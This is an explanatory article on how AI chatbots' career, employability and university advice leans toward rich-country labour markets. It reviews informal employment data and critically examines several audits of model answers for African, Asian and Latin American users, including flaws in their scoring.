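# Bias toward developed-economy labour markets in AI-generated career and employability advice

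## What is the bias, and how do labour markets in poorer countries differ?

Students and jobseekers now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini which jobs to aim for, what to learn and how to apply. Each chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Bias toward developed-economy labour markets is the tendency of chatbots' answers to fit the occupations, credentials, salaries and hiring habits of high-income countries, even when the person asking lives elsewhere. The bias matters most in low- and middle-income countries, where national income per person is below the World Bank's high-income threshold.

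In April 2025, Eze, Lunn and Berhane asked six AI models the same question about entry-level computing jobs, changing only the name of the African country (*Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance*, 2025). For Nigeria, DeepSeek recommended building a profile on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. ChatGPT-4 recommended experience with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing platform, or a rival platform, and Mistral recommended cloud certificates. ChatGPT-4 named an AWS certificate in its answer for Egypt. Newer versions have since replaced all of these models.

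This advice would be reasonable in Toronto. It works where employers advertise vacancies and search LinkedIn for candidates, the exam fee is small next to a first salary, a test centre is within reach, the internet is good enough to study on, and recruiters accept the certificate as proof of skill. Eze and colleagues describe problems with most of these conditions in African countries: high exam costs, few test centres, patchy internet, and local employers who often care more about practical experience than about a global brand. They give no price for the exam, and they rely on other people's studies for what they say about employers.

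### Informal work, scarce vacancies and hiring through contacts

The biggest difference between the labour market this advice fits and the one many users face is informal employment, meaning work without legal or social protection through the job. Most street trade, small farming and casual labour is informal. The 2026 annual report of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, puts the informal share of employment at 90.2% in low-income countries, 83.4% in lower-middle-income countries and 53% in upper-middle-income countries, according to Macao News' *Global employment outlook marred by stalled progress and looming risks*. Lennon's *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (2026) gives the same report's figure for Northern, Southern and Western Europe as 3.6%. Young workers in poor countries fare little better than their elders, with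 86% in informal jobs, against 12% in rich countries, according to ILO figures in Sostav.ru's *МОТ* (2026), a Russian trade-press article.

Labour statisticians agreed in 2023 to count work as informal if labour law, taxation or social protection does not reach it, in law or in practice. ILO analysts have found such jobs inside formal businesses and among skilled workers such as managers and professionals. In Timor-Leste and Cambodia, they make up more than half of public-sector employment, according to People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment*. Pay also varies widely. *Breaking the Vicious Circles of Informal Employment and Low‑Paying Work*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes informal work as often having two tiers, with workers in the lower tier earning less than half their country's median.

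Counts of people in the informal economy are rough. *A case study of South Africa* (Beukes, Du Toit and colleagues, 2025) gives an official survey figure of 3.1 million for that country and another estimate of 7.5 million. The income-group figures are approximate for the same reason, but no plausible correction would bring 83% close to 3.6%.

Much informal work is self-employment, which varies so much between developing countries that a single template for them would fail as badly as an American one. In South Africa, 6% of the working-age population is self-employed, compared with more than 20% in other upper-middle-income countries. Beukes and colleagues attribute this low rate to restrictive regulations, scarce start-up finance and slow growth. Unemployment among South Africans aged 15 to 24 was 62.4% in early 2025. Advising them to start a small business, as one might advise a jobseeker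 in a country with many small traders, ignores the reasons so few South Africans have done so.

The word "entrepreneur" can also mislead. Hooley, Blake and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a career development framework for low- and middle-income countries*, a background paper for the ILO, describe how people in Latin America have come to call street vendors, delivery workers and domestic servants "entrepreneurs". The word gives the work some standing but hides how insecure and badly paid it is. An LLM that has learned about entrepreneurs mainly from stories of funded start-ups will have little useful advice for a street vendor.

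Formal jobs exist in these countries, but few come open. Hooley and colleagues interviewed 19 international experts on careers and skills, who said formal jobs are often concentrated in the public sector. These posts are hard to get, often depend on political affiliation or personal connections, and tend to last until retirement. The experts also thought that people rarely move from informal to formal work, and that those who do usually take unskilled jobs, as when a street cleaner becomes a hotel cleaner. These are generalisations, drawn from interviews and a literature review, about countries as different as Brazil and Togo. But they are consistent with what Lennon reports from the ILO, that the number of decent jobs in sub-Saharan Africa is not keeping pace with the population.

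Informal employers typically hire through relatives and acquaintances rather than a recruitment process, so advice about polishing a CV doesn't help. Contacts matter in rich countries too, but the ILO's *Handbook for career development* (2024), which Hooley and two co-authors wrote as a practical companion to the background paper, says they matter even more where the informal labour market is large. Eze and colleagues make a stronger claim, citing a 2014 World Bank report, that informal search often works better than formal online platforms in many African economies. Online hiring has had twelve years to grow since that report, probably fastest in computing, so the claim is more likely to hold for a market trader than for a software developer in Lagos.

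Cost and language also narrow the options. According to the ILO figures in Macao News, nearly 68% of workers in low-income countries live in extreme or moderate poverty. A graduate is likely to be better off than that, but may still have to discuss with family an exam fee that a Canadian would pay without much thought. The experts Hooley and colleagues interviewed pointed out that English, French or Spanish is often the language of the elite, so many people who want formal work have to build a career in their second or third language. Someone might sell in one language, interview in another and fill in forms in a third, so advice to "improve your communication skills" leaves it unclear which language to work on.

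### What "career" means, and who is there to advise

Hooley and colleagues argue that the word "career" took its modern meaning from the bureaucratic labour markets of rich countries in the twentieth century, where a person could expect to climb from one post to the next. Many people in poorer countries instead get by on whatever work comes up, so some scholars would drop "career" and talk about livelihoods. The ILO team kept both words. They define a career as a person's pathway through life, learning and work, together with the sense the person makes of it, and it need not involve promotion. A livelihood is the capabilities, resources and activities that people need to live. For example, a teacher who tutors privately after school to top up a public salary has a career by the older definition and a livelihood that is partly informal.

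The meaning of "employability" also varies between labour markets. In the ILO handbook, it depends on technical skills and core skills: social and emotional, cognitive, basic digital, and basic skills for green jobs. The cognitive skills include managing one's own career, which involves different things in different markets. An English framework that Hooley and colleagues reviewed includes preparing for recruitment and selection processes. The ILO's own list of sixteen capabilities, which Hooley and colleagues drew up for poorer countries, includes being part of a family, acting entrepreneurially and building networks, which extends to managing ties of kinship and patronage. Older frameworks assume that employers have personnel departments and recognise qualifications, and that professional bodies and trade unions exist.

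The ILO list has a weakness as a yardstick for chatbots. Hooley and his co-authors acknowledge that existing frameworks rest mostly on the experience of practitioners and policymakers, with little evidence that the listed skills lead to success. They also used psychological research on career outcomes to build their own framework, but found very little to draw on about informal economies. The list is therefore informed opinion about what good advice should cover, and nobody has shown that people who follow it do better.

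A human counsellor could supply the local knowledge that a chatbot lacks, but most people in poorer countries cannot get to one. Hooley and colleagues found that where guidance exists, it is often found in private schools or offered to those who can pay, and public services concentrate on cities and the formal economy. Teachers with no special training frequently provide it. Many programmes depend on funding from international bodies and shrink when it runs out. Some countries do more. India has run a free national careers service since 2015, online and through local centres, and several Latin American countries have public programmes. South Africa has one of the better systems in its region, but Beukes and colleagues report that even there, officials at the basic education department won senior approval for a dedicated careers unit and then could not fund it. The same project concluded that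 every school, or at least every cluster of schools, needs a trained career practitioner.

In poorer countries, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often an uncle, an overstretched teacher, or nobody. Professional counsellors can have the same bias, because career guidance in these countries often draws on theories and models from rich ones. Hooley and his co-authors wrote their framework largely for that reason. The bias is older than LLMs, but a chatbot can spread it further by giving the same imported advice to anyone with a phone.

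### Four failures

People tend to use the label "Western bias" for every complaint about this kind of advice. These complaints cover at least four different problems, which differ in what the user has told the model and in what goes wrong afterwards.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rich-country default | The user has not said where they live, and the model answers for a high-income labour market. | Someone in Lusaka asks how to become an electrician and gets the licensing steps for Texas. |
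| Insensitivity to country | The user names a country, and the substance of the advice hardly changes. | Mistral's answer for Nigeria named the country but no Nigerian employer, institution or policy. |
| Nationality stereotyping | The model suggests lower-status or lower-paid work because of the user's country of origin. | Two accountants with the same record ask for ideas; the Canadian gets audit firms, the Ghanaian gets warehouse shifts. |
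| Local factual error | The model tries to fit the country and gets wages, employers, licences or institutions wrong. | ChatGPT-4 called Morocco bilingual in French and Arabic; its constitution makes Amazigh (Berber) official alongside Arabic. |

The electrician and the accountants are hypothetical. The Nigerian and Moroccan answers come from Eze and colleagues.

It is useful to distinguish these problems because fixing one can make another worse. Suppose a developer addresses the rich-country default by having the chatbot guess the user's country from a name, a dialect or an internet address. The electrician in Lusaka may now get advice suited to Zambia, but the Ghanaian accountant may be offered the warehouse shifts, because the model has one more cue to stereotype from. If the developer then tells the model to ignore nationality altogether, the stereotyping may fade, but the model becomes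 insensitive to country again and gives the same answer for every country.

Career advice with local detail can contain local errors that generic advice avoids. A model pushed to name Nigerian employers, salaries and licensing bodies will name some, including ones it has little information about. A false licensing rule may do more harm than a vague tip about teamwork, since the user has no reason to doubt it. But restricting the model to high-confidence claims is likely to shift its advice back toward the countries it has the most information about.

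Researchers usually measure these biases with an audit, in which they send a model controlled prompts, vary one detail such as country, and compare the answers. Different answers are a good sign when testing for insensitivity to country but a warning sign when testing for nationality stereotyping. The correct interpretation depends on whether the country in the prompt is where the person will work or where they come from. Someone looking for work in Accra needs advice about Accra, while a Ghanaian looking for work in Toronto needs advice about Toronto, and nationality should affect the advice only where it changes the facts, as with work permits or the recognition of a degree. Prompts that leave the place of work unclear ("I am from Ghana, what jobs should I look for?") make the results hard to interpret.

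### When global advice is the right advice

One could fairly argue that the Nigerian graduate got good advice, because cloud skills are portable, foreign clients can hire remotely, and many graduates want to leave. Jobs that depend on foreign demand tend to pay better and to be less informal, especially in low- and middle-income countries, according to Altiorem's *World of work series*, a summary of the ILO's 2026 report. The ILO handbook, written for these labour markets, also covers digital credentials, digital work, international mobility and using social media to widen one's network, so a chatbot that suggests networking online is not obviously making a mistake.

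How much the global route improves a person's chances is less clear. About 75% of Africa's trade-oriented jobs are informal, compared with 85% of all jobs on the continent, according to an ILO brief of October 2026 reported in Africapreneurs' *75% of Africa's Trade Jobs Are Still Informal* (2026). Migrants make up 4.9% of the world's labour force, according to an ILO estimate that Hooley and colleagues cite. These figures don't measure the chances of a computing graduate in Lagos, who starts well ahead of the average worker, but they make it strange to present work for foreign employers, or a move abroad, as the ordinary path.

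Advice is therefore biased when it leaves out the local options and the odds of success, not simply when it mentions LinkedIn, AWS or a job in Berlin. The graduate's answer could keep the certificate, but it would be much better if it also compared the exam fee with a starting salary in Nigeria, said whether employers there ask for the certificate, named local firms and public bodies that take on juniors, and explained that a recommendation from a former classmate is likely to help more than an online profile. Sometimes nobody knows the odds, since poor labour-market information is one of the features that Hooley and colleagues list for these countries. In that case, it helps to tell the user so before they pay for the exam.

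The test applies in the other direction too. A chatbot that steers the same graduate toward family contacts and a phone-repair stall, and never mentions cloud work for a foreign client, has also left out options, possibly because of where the graduate comes from.

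## Does the advice change when the user names a developing country?

When a user names a developing country, chatbots tend to add local references but leave the core of their advice mostly unchanged. The main evidence is the African audit that Eze and colleagues posted in October 2025 and revised in January 2026, which is the source of the Nigerian, Egyptian and Moroccan examples above. The study is small and has some large gaps, but nobody appears to have repeated it on the models of 2026, so its details matter more.

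### How the African audit worked

The six chatbots were Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek-V2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4. Eze and colleagues asked each one about Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Tunisia and Zambia, once per country, in English and with no follow-up questions. They collected the 60 answers from Nigeria within 48 hours in April 2025, using the companies' own websites and a new account for each chatbot.

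Eze and colleagues asked what "LLM skills or competencies" students "applying for a computing job in [Country] need to know", and how they should "prepare for an entry-level position". The prompt printed in the paper's appendix is worded slightly differently. They wanted general career advice and treated the answers as such, although the phrase "LLM skills" suggests a question about AI.

They then checked each answer for four things: a reference to the local tech industry, attention to language or culture, a national policy or regulation, and a local institution or training programme. Each was worth one point, for a total of 0 to 4. Only specific references counted. Mentioning the guidelines of NITDA, Nigeria's information technology agency, would earn the policy point, but a reminder to "be aware of local regulations" would not.

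Two authors coded all 60 answers independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They agreed on 93.8% of 1,200 yes/no decisions, which also covered the skills each answer mentioned. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.874, where 1 is perfect. It was lowest, though still respectable, for local context (0.756), the part that matters for this question.

### What the sixty answers contained

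The answers earned 85 of the 240 available points (35.4%). The table shows how many of each model's ten answers earned each point.

| Model | Local tech industry | Language or culture | National policy | Local institution | Published share of all 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 50.0% |
| Claude | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40.0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 32.5% |
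| Gemini | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 22.5% |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the points came from mentioning the tech industry or a language. Answers rarely mentioned policies or institutions, and Claude, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini earned no points for either in 30 answers. Egypt scored lowest, with three of a possible 24 points, although it ranks first in Africa on the AI readiness index that Eze and colleagues used to choose their countries. Tunisia scored highest, with 12.

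Eze and colleagues report that the models recommended similar technical and professional skills for every country. Python appeared in all 60 answers and cloud computing in 47. This finding bears most directly on insensitivity to country, but it is also reported in the least detail. The published table counts mentions of skills by model, not by country, so we can't tell from it how much the list for Zambia differed from the list for Egypt. Eze and colleagues have made the answers available, so someone could check.

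The answers are so similar that a reader would struggle to match them to countries if the names were removed. Gemini's advice for students in Nigeria was to "connect with professionals on LinkedIn and other platforms", and DeepSeek's was similar. Claude's advice for students in Morocco was to "obtain relevant certifications from cloud providers (AWS, Azure, GCP)", which is close to ChatGPT-4's advice for Egypt.

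Similar skill lists for different countries can be appropriate, though. Python works the same way in Zambia and France, and a beginner in either country needs to know how to program. Eze and colleagues didn't compare the lists with what employers in each country ask for, so the audit doesn't show how much the lists should have differed. Similar advice on how to prepare is easier to criticise, because local costs and hiring habits matter more there.

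### What a local reference is worth

Even the answers with the most local references can consist mostly of generic advice. Llama's answer for Tunisia scored 4 out of 4, but it opens with a list of languages, algorithms and cloud platforms that would fit any country, and then recommends coding websites, personal projects and certificates. The Tunisian material comes at the end, in a set of extra tips.

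One tip is to keep up with the country's digital initiatives, such as the "Digital Tunisia 2020" strategy, although 2020 was already five years past by April 2025. The answer also lists STEG, the national electricity and gas company, among notable companies in Tunisia's tech industry. Some of the other names, such as the start-ups InstaDeep and Expensya, are more useful, and a graduate could look them up. But the answer doesn't specify which of these companies hire juniors, what they pay, or how to get an interview.

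ChatGPT-4's answer for Egypt scored only 2. It named a training scheme, run by the accounting firm PwC, that offers certificates in AWS and in SAP business software. A student could apply to the scheme if it was open. The coders gave no point for a local institution, presumably because PwC is a global firm. The scoring rewards naming an old government strategy, though a student would probably get more from the PwC scheme.

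Besides ChatGPT-4's mistake in calling Morocco bilingual, Eze and colleagues criticise Gemini for writing that "French and Arabic proficiency are essential in Morocco". But telling a computing graduate to have good French and Arabic is local advice and seems sensible, so it is hard to see it as a sign of a Western template.

The coding of these two answers is also inconsistent. In the paper's appendix, ChatGPT-4's answer for Morocco gets the point for language and Gemini's does not, though both name the same two languages. ChatGPT-4 also has one point for Zambia in the appendix but three in a table in the main text.

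Most of these slips are small, but one affects a headline finding. Eze and colleagues count 15 answers with no local reference in their results section but 32 in their discussion, and their conclusion repeats the larger count as "over half". Adding up the scores in the appendix gives 16, about a quarter of the answers, and ten of those came from Mistral.

### What the audit cannot show

Eze and colleagues describe their results as evidence of Western-centric bias. They interpret the answers using the theory of digital colonialism, which holds that powerful countries and companies use technology to keep control over poorer countries. The audit doesn't test that interpretation because it includes no high-income country for comparison. If they had asked about Canada, an answer that mentioned Python, AWS and LinkedIn but nothing Canadian would also have scored 0.

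Eze and colleagues measured how often local references are missing. To show a bias toward rich countries, they would have needed evidence that the models do better for Canada than for Kenya, or that the advice for Kenya fits Canada better than it fits Kenya. The quotes about cloud certificates suggest such a bias, but they are selected examples. The 35.4% also has no benchmark, and Eze and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what level is acceptable would take more research with African educators and students.

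The prompt's wording also limits what these results show. The coders counted 894 mentions of AI, machine learning and language processing, against 181 of programming, but the prompt was a request for "LLM skills", so these counts don't show that chatbots push African students toward AI. Such a narrow technical question may also have reduced the local content in the answers. Someone who asked how to find a first computing job in Ghana might have received more information about Ghana.

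Another weakness is that Eze and colleagues asked each model only once per country. They say that repeated prompts gave consistent answers in early tests. That may be true of the broad content, but each point in their scoring can depend on a single phrase. An answer for Kenya may mention the mobile-money service M-Pesa in one run and omit it in the next. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) examined such variation in another field and found that most of the spread in its numerical recommendations came from the model writing different advice in response to the same prompt. With ten answers per model, the gap between Llama and Mistral is too wide to be luck, but the gap between Claude and ChatGPT-4 might be.

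The African audit used English prompts, but a student in Dakar or Tunis might ask in French or Arabic. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), a study of AI search, found that a model recommended mostly global suppliers when asked in English but named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language. If career advice works the same way, the audit understates how local the answers can be.

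Other languages can bring out other problems, however. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared what models say when asked directly about gender with what they write when producing media content. The content leaned clearly toward men in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili. It showed no clear lean in Hausa, or when English prompts named India, Nigeria or Kenya. An audit in English alone could therefore miss both local detail and biases that users get in their own language.

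A smaller limitation is that every question came from Nigeria. Some chatbots adjust their answers to the user's internet address, so the answers for Morocco may not match what a Moroccan would have seen. Another is that the countries covered were among Africa's best prepared for AI. Models probably have less information about countries lower down the ranking, and I would be surprised if they produced more local answers there.

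### Do open models give more local advice?

Based on their results, Eze and colleagues recommend that African universities favour open models, which developers let others download and adapt. Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral are open, while ChatGPT-4, Claude and Gemini are not. An open model had the top overall score in nine of the ten countries.

That overall score is a different measure from the count of local references. The coders rated each answer from 0 to 5 on four qualities and combined the ratings like this:

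Overall score = 0.40 × technical coverage + 0.25 × local context + 0.20 × balance of technical and professional skills + 0.15 × depth of practical guidance

Local context makes up only a quarter of the total score. An answer with no local content can still earn 3.75 out of 5 if it is perfect on everything else. Claude averaged less than that, 3.46, although it mentioned something local for eight countries. Mistral averaged 3.90, the same as ChatGPT-4, without a single local reference.

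Mistral's score is odd for another reason. Its full marks for technical coverage and balance contribute 3.00, and full marks for depth would add 0.75, so at least the last 0.15 must have come from local context. The coders must therefore have given Mistral an average of at least 0.6 out of 5 for local context, although they found none when they counted. In Senegal, Mistral tied with Llama at 4.10, though Llama's answer mentioned the local tech industry and language and Mistral's mentioned neither.

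The total in the worked example also doesn't match its ratings. Eze and colleagues list ratings of 5, 4, 5 and 5 for Llama's answer for Morocco and a total of 4.6, but the formula gives 4.75. A 4 for depth would give 4.6, so the error may be in the rating rather than the sum. The difference of 0.15 equals one point on the depth scale in one answer, and is also the margin by which DeepSeek came first in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa and Senegal.

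The case for open models is weak on local references alone. By the published totals, the three open models earned 39% of the available points and the three closed ones 32%. The gap is small because two open models did well and the third did worse than every other model. Eze and colleagues note this split and warn against sweeping claims about open models, but they still recommend that universities prioritise them.

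Eze and colleagues suggest that open models might do better because open-source communities hold collaborative values, or because these models take in local data more readily. Neither explanation fits very well, since Llama was built by Meta, an American company, and DeepSeek by a Chinese one, so neither is an African community project. Eze and colleagues also mention size, describing Mistral as much smaller than Llama. Size seems to me a more plausible explanation for Mistral's zero than its licence.

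Length might explain part of it too. The Llama answer for Tunisia is about twice as long as the Mistral answer for Nigeria, and a longer answer has more chances to mention something local. The scoring doesn't adjust for length. The audit shows that Llama 3 named more local things than its rivals in April 2025. That isn't a reason for a university to choose open models now, though there are good reasons to, such as cost and the freedom to adapt them.

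### Local words around the same advice

Research on financial advice has examined more directly whether the recommendation itself changes. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a 2026 working paper from SAFE, a finance research institute in Frankfurt, gave leading models the same investment problem for 21 countries, each in its own language. The recommended portfolios were nearly uniform across countries, even though the explanations referred to local conditions. The choice of model affected the recommendation more than the household's country did.

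Those explanations would score well on a count of local references like the African one, because it measures whether local material is present, not whether it changes the advice. The career equivalent, which Llama's Tunisian answer looks a lot like, would be an answer that mentions Kenya's mobile-money industry and then recommends the same AWS certificate as it would for Germany.

The SAFE result also makes it harder to blame the sameness on English, since asking in the local language didn't produce local portfolios. But some uniformity is more reasonable in investment advice than in career advice, because a saver in Nairobi can, in principle, hold much the same global shares as a saver in Munich, while a jobseeker in Nairobi mostly has to find an employer there.

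In at least one financial test, models took some account of the user's country. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models for portfolios to suit 64 investor profiles, which differed in home country, appetite for risk and other details. They concluded that the models generally took important investor characteristics into account, and there were signs of home bias, a preference for investments from the investor's own country. Home bias isn't necessarily good advice, though.

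Naming a place can also sharply change a recommendation. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), adding one sentence that put the patient in the United States raised the share of answers recommending an emergency room from 0% to 73% in Hindi and from 13% to 70% in Spanish. Each condition had 30 answers, and these increases are far too big to be chance. English answers barely changed, which fits the idea that the model already assumed an American patient.

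Models do act on a location when they associate it with a different course of action. But the medical test named the United States, about which models have plenty of information, so it doesn't show that naming Zambia would make them use facts about Zambia.

### Newer models, and countries outside Africa

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) is the closest thing to a later audit of career advice, though it covers personal dilemmas, several of them about work. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas. In one, a student wants to drop a degree that their parents chose. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Some prompts ended with a sentence naming the user's country, such as "I am from India". The ten countries included Nigeria, India, China, Brazil and Mexico, as well as Germany, Japan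 and the United States.

Naming the country changed the advice, and for India it changed considerably. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The dilemmas used for Nigeria averaged 4.17 when posed in English with no country named. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average to 3.78. With the country named, the average was 3.05 for India, 3.50 for both China and Mexico, 4.02 for Brazil and 4.40 for Germany.

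Jeripity Venkata nevertheless concludes that the advice stays too individualist. On average, it was 0.76 points more individualist than answers from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. This conclusion is less well supported than the finding that the advice changed, because the benchmark for each dilemma is a single survey question, and some questions are a poor match. The question for the arranged marriage dilemma is about divorce. The one for the student's dilemma is about authority, and on it China gets the lowest possible score and Mexico the highest.

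Matching national opinion is also a doubtful goal. One of the largest gaps came from a dilemma in which a newly married woman writes that she doesn't want to give up her career, but her husband expects her to leave her job. All three models tended to support her, which counts as bias under the scoring wherever most people in her country would side with her husband. Career advisers would disagree about how hard to press family expectations on her, but few would use average national opinion to decide.

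The pattern reversed for workplace behaviour. When an employee was sure that a manager had made a bad decision, the models advised more caution than the survey benchmark implied, so Western advice does not uniformly encourage people to follow their dreams.

Language had no consistent effect on these newer models. When both versions of the prompt named the country, asking in the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4's showed no significant difference. A jobseeker can't assume that switching to Hindi or Portuguese will make the advice more local.

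Jeripity Venkata's audit improves on the African one by including rich countries and specifying the exact model versions. But it measures values rather than job advice, so it can't show whether the models named employers, hiring routes or wages in Nigeria. The phrase "I am from Nigeria" also leaves it unclear where the user works or wants to work.

Some evidence on facts comes from a wider range of models. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about things that vary by place, such as emergency numbers, currencies and laws. In one part of the test, the prompt named the country, as in "Locale: Mexico".

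Among models that got more than 70% of these questions right, the more accurate ones had a larger share of American answers among their mistakes (correlation 0.64). This is closer to evidence of a tilt than anything in the African audit, because it shows which country the wrong answers came from. But the more accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so they may still give fewer American answers overall. For a user in Mexico, the more accurate model is probably still the safer choice, though its occasional mistakes may look normal to an American developer checking the output.

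The ten-country test has no equivalent for Asia or Latin America. *RupeeBias* (2026) is an Indian audit of advice on salaries, raises and freelance rates for technology workers. It varies the user's demographic identity and the language of the prompt, but the country is always India, so it can't show whether naming India changes the advice.

*Web search in Latin America* (2026) varies the user's location but studies news rather than career advice. It found that language models used less local and less diverse news than search engines did. It also cites earlier research on travel advice, in which models suggested fewer places and gave less detail for lower-income countries. A chatbot that searches the web for vacancies in Lima or La Paz could similarly overlook local job boards and small employers, but no audit has tested this yet.

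## Do models send students to universities in rich countries?

Small open models often recommend universities in rich countries. In a 2025 audit of three such models, more than half of the universities they suggested were American or British. No one has published an equivalent test of larger models, and the closest research on them has mixed results.

Choosing a university is part of career advice because it affects which employers will consider a graduate, which professional bodies will recognise the degree, and how much debt the family takes on. For students who go abroad, it also affects where they can legally work afterwards. A bad choice of university is therefore much more serious than taking an unnecessary cloud certificate.

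Some students already ask chatbots about degrees and jobs together. *The ChatGPT Generation* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on a September 2025 survey of about 1,600 new international students in the US and UK. Of these students, 17% had used AI in their first search for a university, and 34% of those users had asked about career outcomes. Use was higher among students from the Philippines (nearly 30%) and Vietnam (25%), and lower among those from South Asia, Latin America and Africa. O'Brien works for a company that recruits international students. The survey left out everyone who stayed in their home country, so it can't show whether chatbots make people more likely to study abroad.

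### What the audit found

Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. These open models have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far fewer than the models behind leading chatbots. Shailya and colleagues chose them partly because small models are practical for real chatbots. This is a fair reason, since a school or start-up with little money may well build its advice chatbot on one.

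The study used 360 fictional students, one for each combination of 40 nationalities, three genders (male, female and transgender) and three financial backgrounds (low-, moderate- and high-class). In each prompt, a student finishing a first degree asked for three universities offering a master's programme "where I have a good chance of acceptance". Each model received every prompt ten times.

Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for American and British universities. Those two countries have 19% (287 of 1,503) of the universities in the QS world ranking, which Shailya and colleagues used as their list. Llama named the widest range, 481 universities in about 60 countries, while Gemma named only 96 in 22.

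The models didn't always give three suggestions. Three per answer would have made 10,800 per model, but the published totals are 13,176 for Llama and 6,900 for Gemma. Llama must often have listed extra universities, and many of Gemma's answers were presumably incomplete or unreadable by the software.

In a shorter version of the test, the prompt gave the student's nationality but not their gender or finances. The table shows the university each model named most often.

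| Nationality | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Chicago | Edinburgh | UC Berkeley |
| British | Oxford | Edinburgh | Imperial College London |
| Chinese | Oxford | Edinburgh | MIT |
| Nigerian | Oxford | Edinburgh | Manchester |
| Indian | Oxford | Edinburgh | Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Cuban | Oxford | Edinburgh | UC Berkeley |

Llama's answers were clearly not tailored to the student's country, and they suit an American no better than a Nigerian. Gemma and Mistral most often suggested a university at home to American and British students, but one abroad to Chinese, Nigerian, Indian and Cuban students. These are only the most common answers, and Chinese universities may have appeared further down the list for Chinese students.

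The prompt gives a nationality but not a place of residence, the same ambiguity as in Jeripity Venkata's audit. The main prompt also gives no grades, subject or budget, so no adviser could judge the student's chance of acceptance. A human counsellor would ask about these things before suggesting Oxford, but the prompts required answers in a strict format, which left little room for questions.

### How the audit scored the fit with the student

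Shailya and colleagues designed two scores to go beyond counting countries. The first, the Demographic Representation Score, is meant to show how well a recommendation fits the student. It is the average of three parts: accessibility, reputation and academic fit. Accessibility depends on distance:

Accessibility = e^(−λd)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the capital of the student's country and the capital of the university's country. λ sets how fast the score falls with distance, and is 0.0001 for high-class students, 0.0005 for moderate-class students and 0.001 for low-class students. A university in the student's own country always scores 1. London is about 4,800 km from Abuja, so every British university scores 0.62 for a high-class Nigerian student, 0.09 for a moderate-class one and 0.01 for a low-class one.

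The formula uses distance as a crude substitute for cost and leaves out fees, living costs, scholarships and visas. Shailya and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reflect real financial or visa constraints. For a Mexican student, it rates American universities as far more accessible than Argentine ones simply because Washington is less than half as far from Mexico City as Buenos Aires is.

The formula also misses one of its designers' targets. They wanted a middle-class student's score to fall between 0.2 and 0.6 for a university 6,000 to 8,000 km away, but with their value of λ it falls between 0.02 and 0.05.

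Reputation runs from 1 for the top university in the QS ranking to 0 for any university ranked 1,200th or lower. Academic fit measures the overlap between the student's subjects and the recommended programmes, but the published averages don't include it. They are the sum of accessibility and reputation, divided by two for Gemma and Mistral but by three for Llama.

This error puts Llama (0.39) behind Mistral (0.46) in the first table. Dividing by two for all three models gives Llama 0.58, the figure in a later table of the paper, and moves it into first place.

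The reputation scores are more informative when considered separately. Mistral's average was 0.96 for high-class students and 0.57 for low-class students, equivalent to world ranks of about 44th and about 513th. Llama's drop was smaller, from about 116th to 249th. Shailya and colleagues call this "digital gatekeeping" because scholarships could make the better universities affordable.

Some difference is defensible, since a lower-ranked university near home may be the only one a poor student can afford. But a student who never hears about a funded place can't apply for it, so a better answer would include both the local university and the funded place.

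The recommended subject also varied with gender. The models tended to suggest engineering and computer science to men, social policy to women, and gender studies or social work to transgender students. Some of these differences remained even when the prompt described a strong engineering background.

### How one name can be worth full marks

The second score, the Geographic Representation Score (GRS), is meant to show how well a model covers the universities of each country. Suppose a country has N universities on the QS list, and the model names k of them at least once. The calculation is:

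1. Representation = k/N, up to a maximum of 1.
2. Availability = N/1,503, the country's share of the list.
3. Scaled representation = representation ÷ availability = 1,503k/N², again up to a maximum of 1.
4. GRS = √(scaled representation × reputational coverage).

Reputational coverage is the average local reputation of the universities a model recommended, weighted by how often it recommended each one. Local reputation, as the paper defines it, is 1 for the country's best-ranked university and 0 for its lowest-ranked.

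The table works through Llama's scores for three countries. The counts of universities follow from the proportions in the paper.

| | United States | Nigeria | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities on the list (N) | 197 | 2 | 46 |
| Universities Llama named (k) | 47 | 2 | 1 |
| Names needed for full scaled representation | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Scaled representation | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Reputational coverage | 0.925 | 0.083 | 0 |
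| GRS | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0 |

For the US, 1,503 × 47 ÷ 197² is 1.82, which the cap reduces to 1. The GRS is then the square root of 0.925, or 0.96.

Shailya and colleagues wanted to stop countries with many universities from dominating the results. But k/N already adjusts for the size of a country's university system, and step 3 adjusts for it again. As a result, any country with 38 or fewer universities on the list needs only one named university to get the maximum score for scaled representation. These countries include Canada (30) and South Africa (11) as well as Nigeria, while the US needs 26 named universities.

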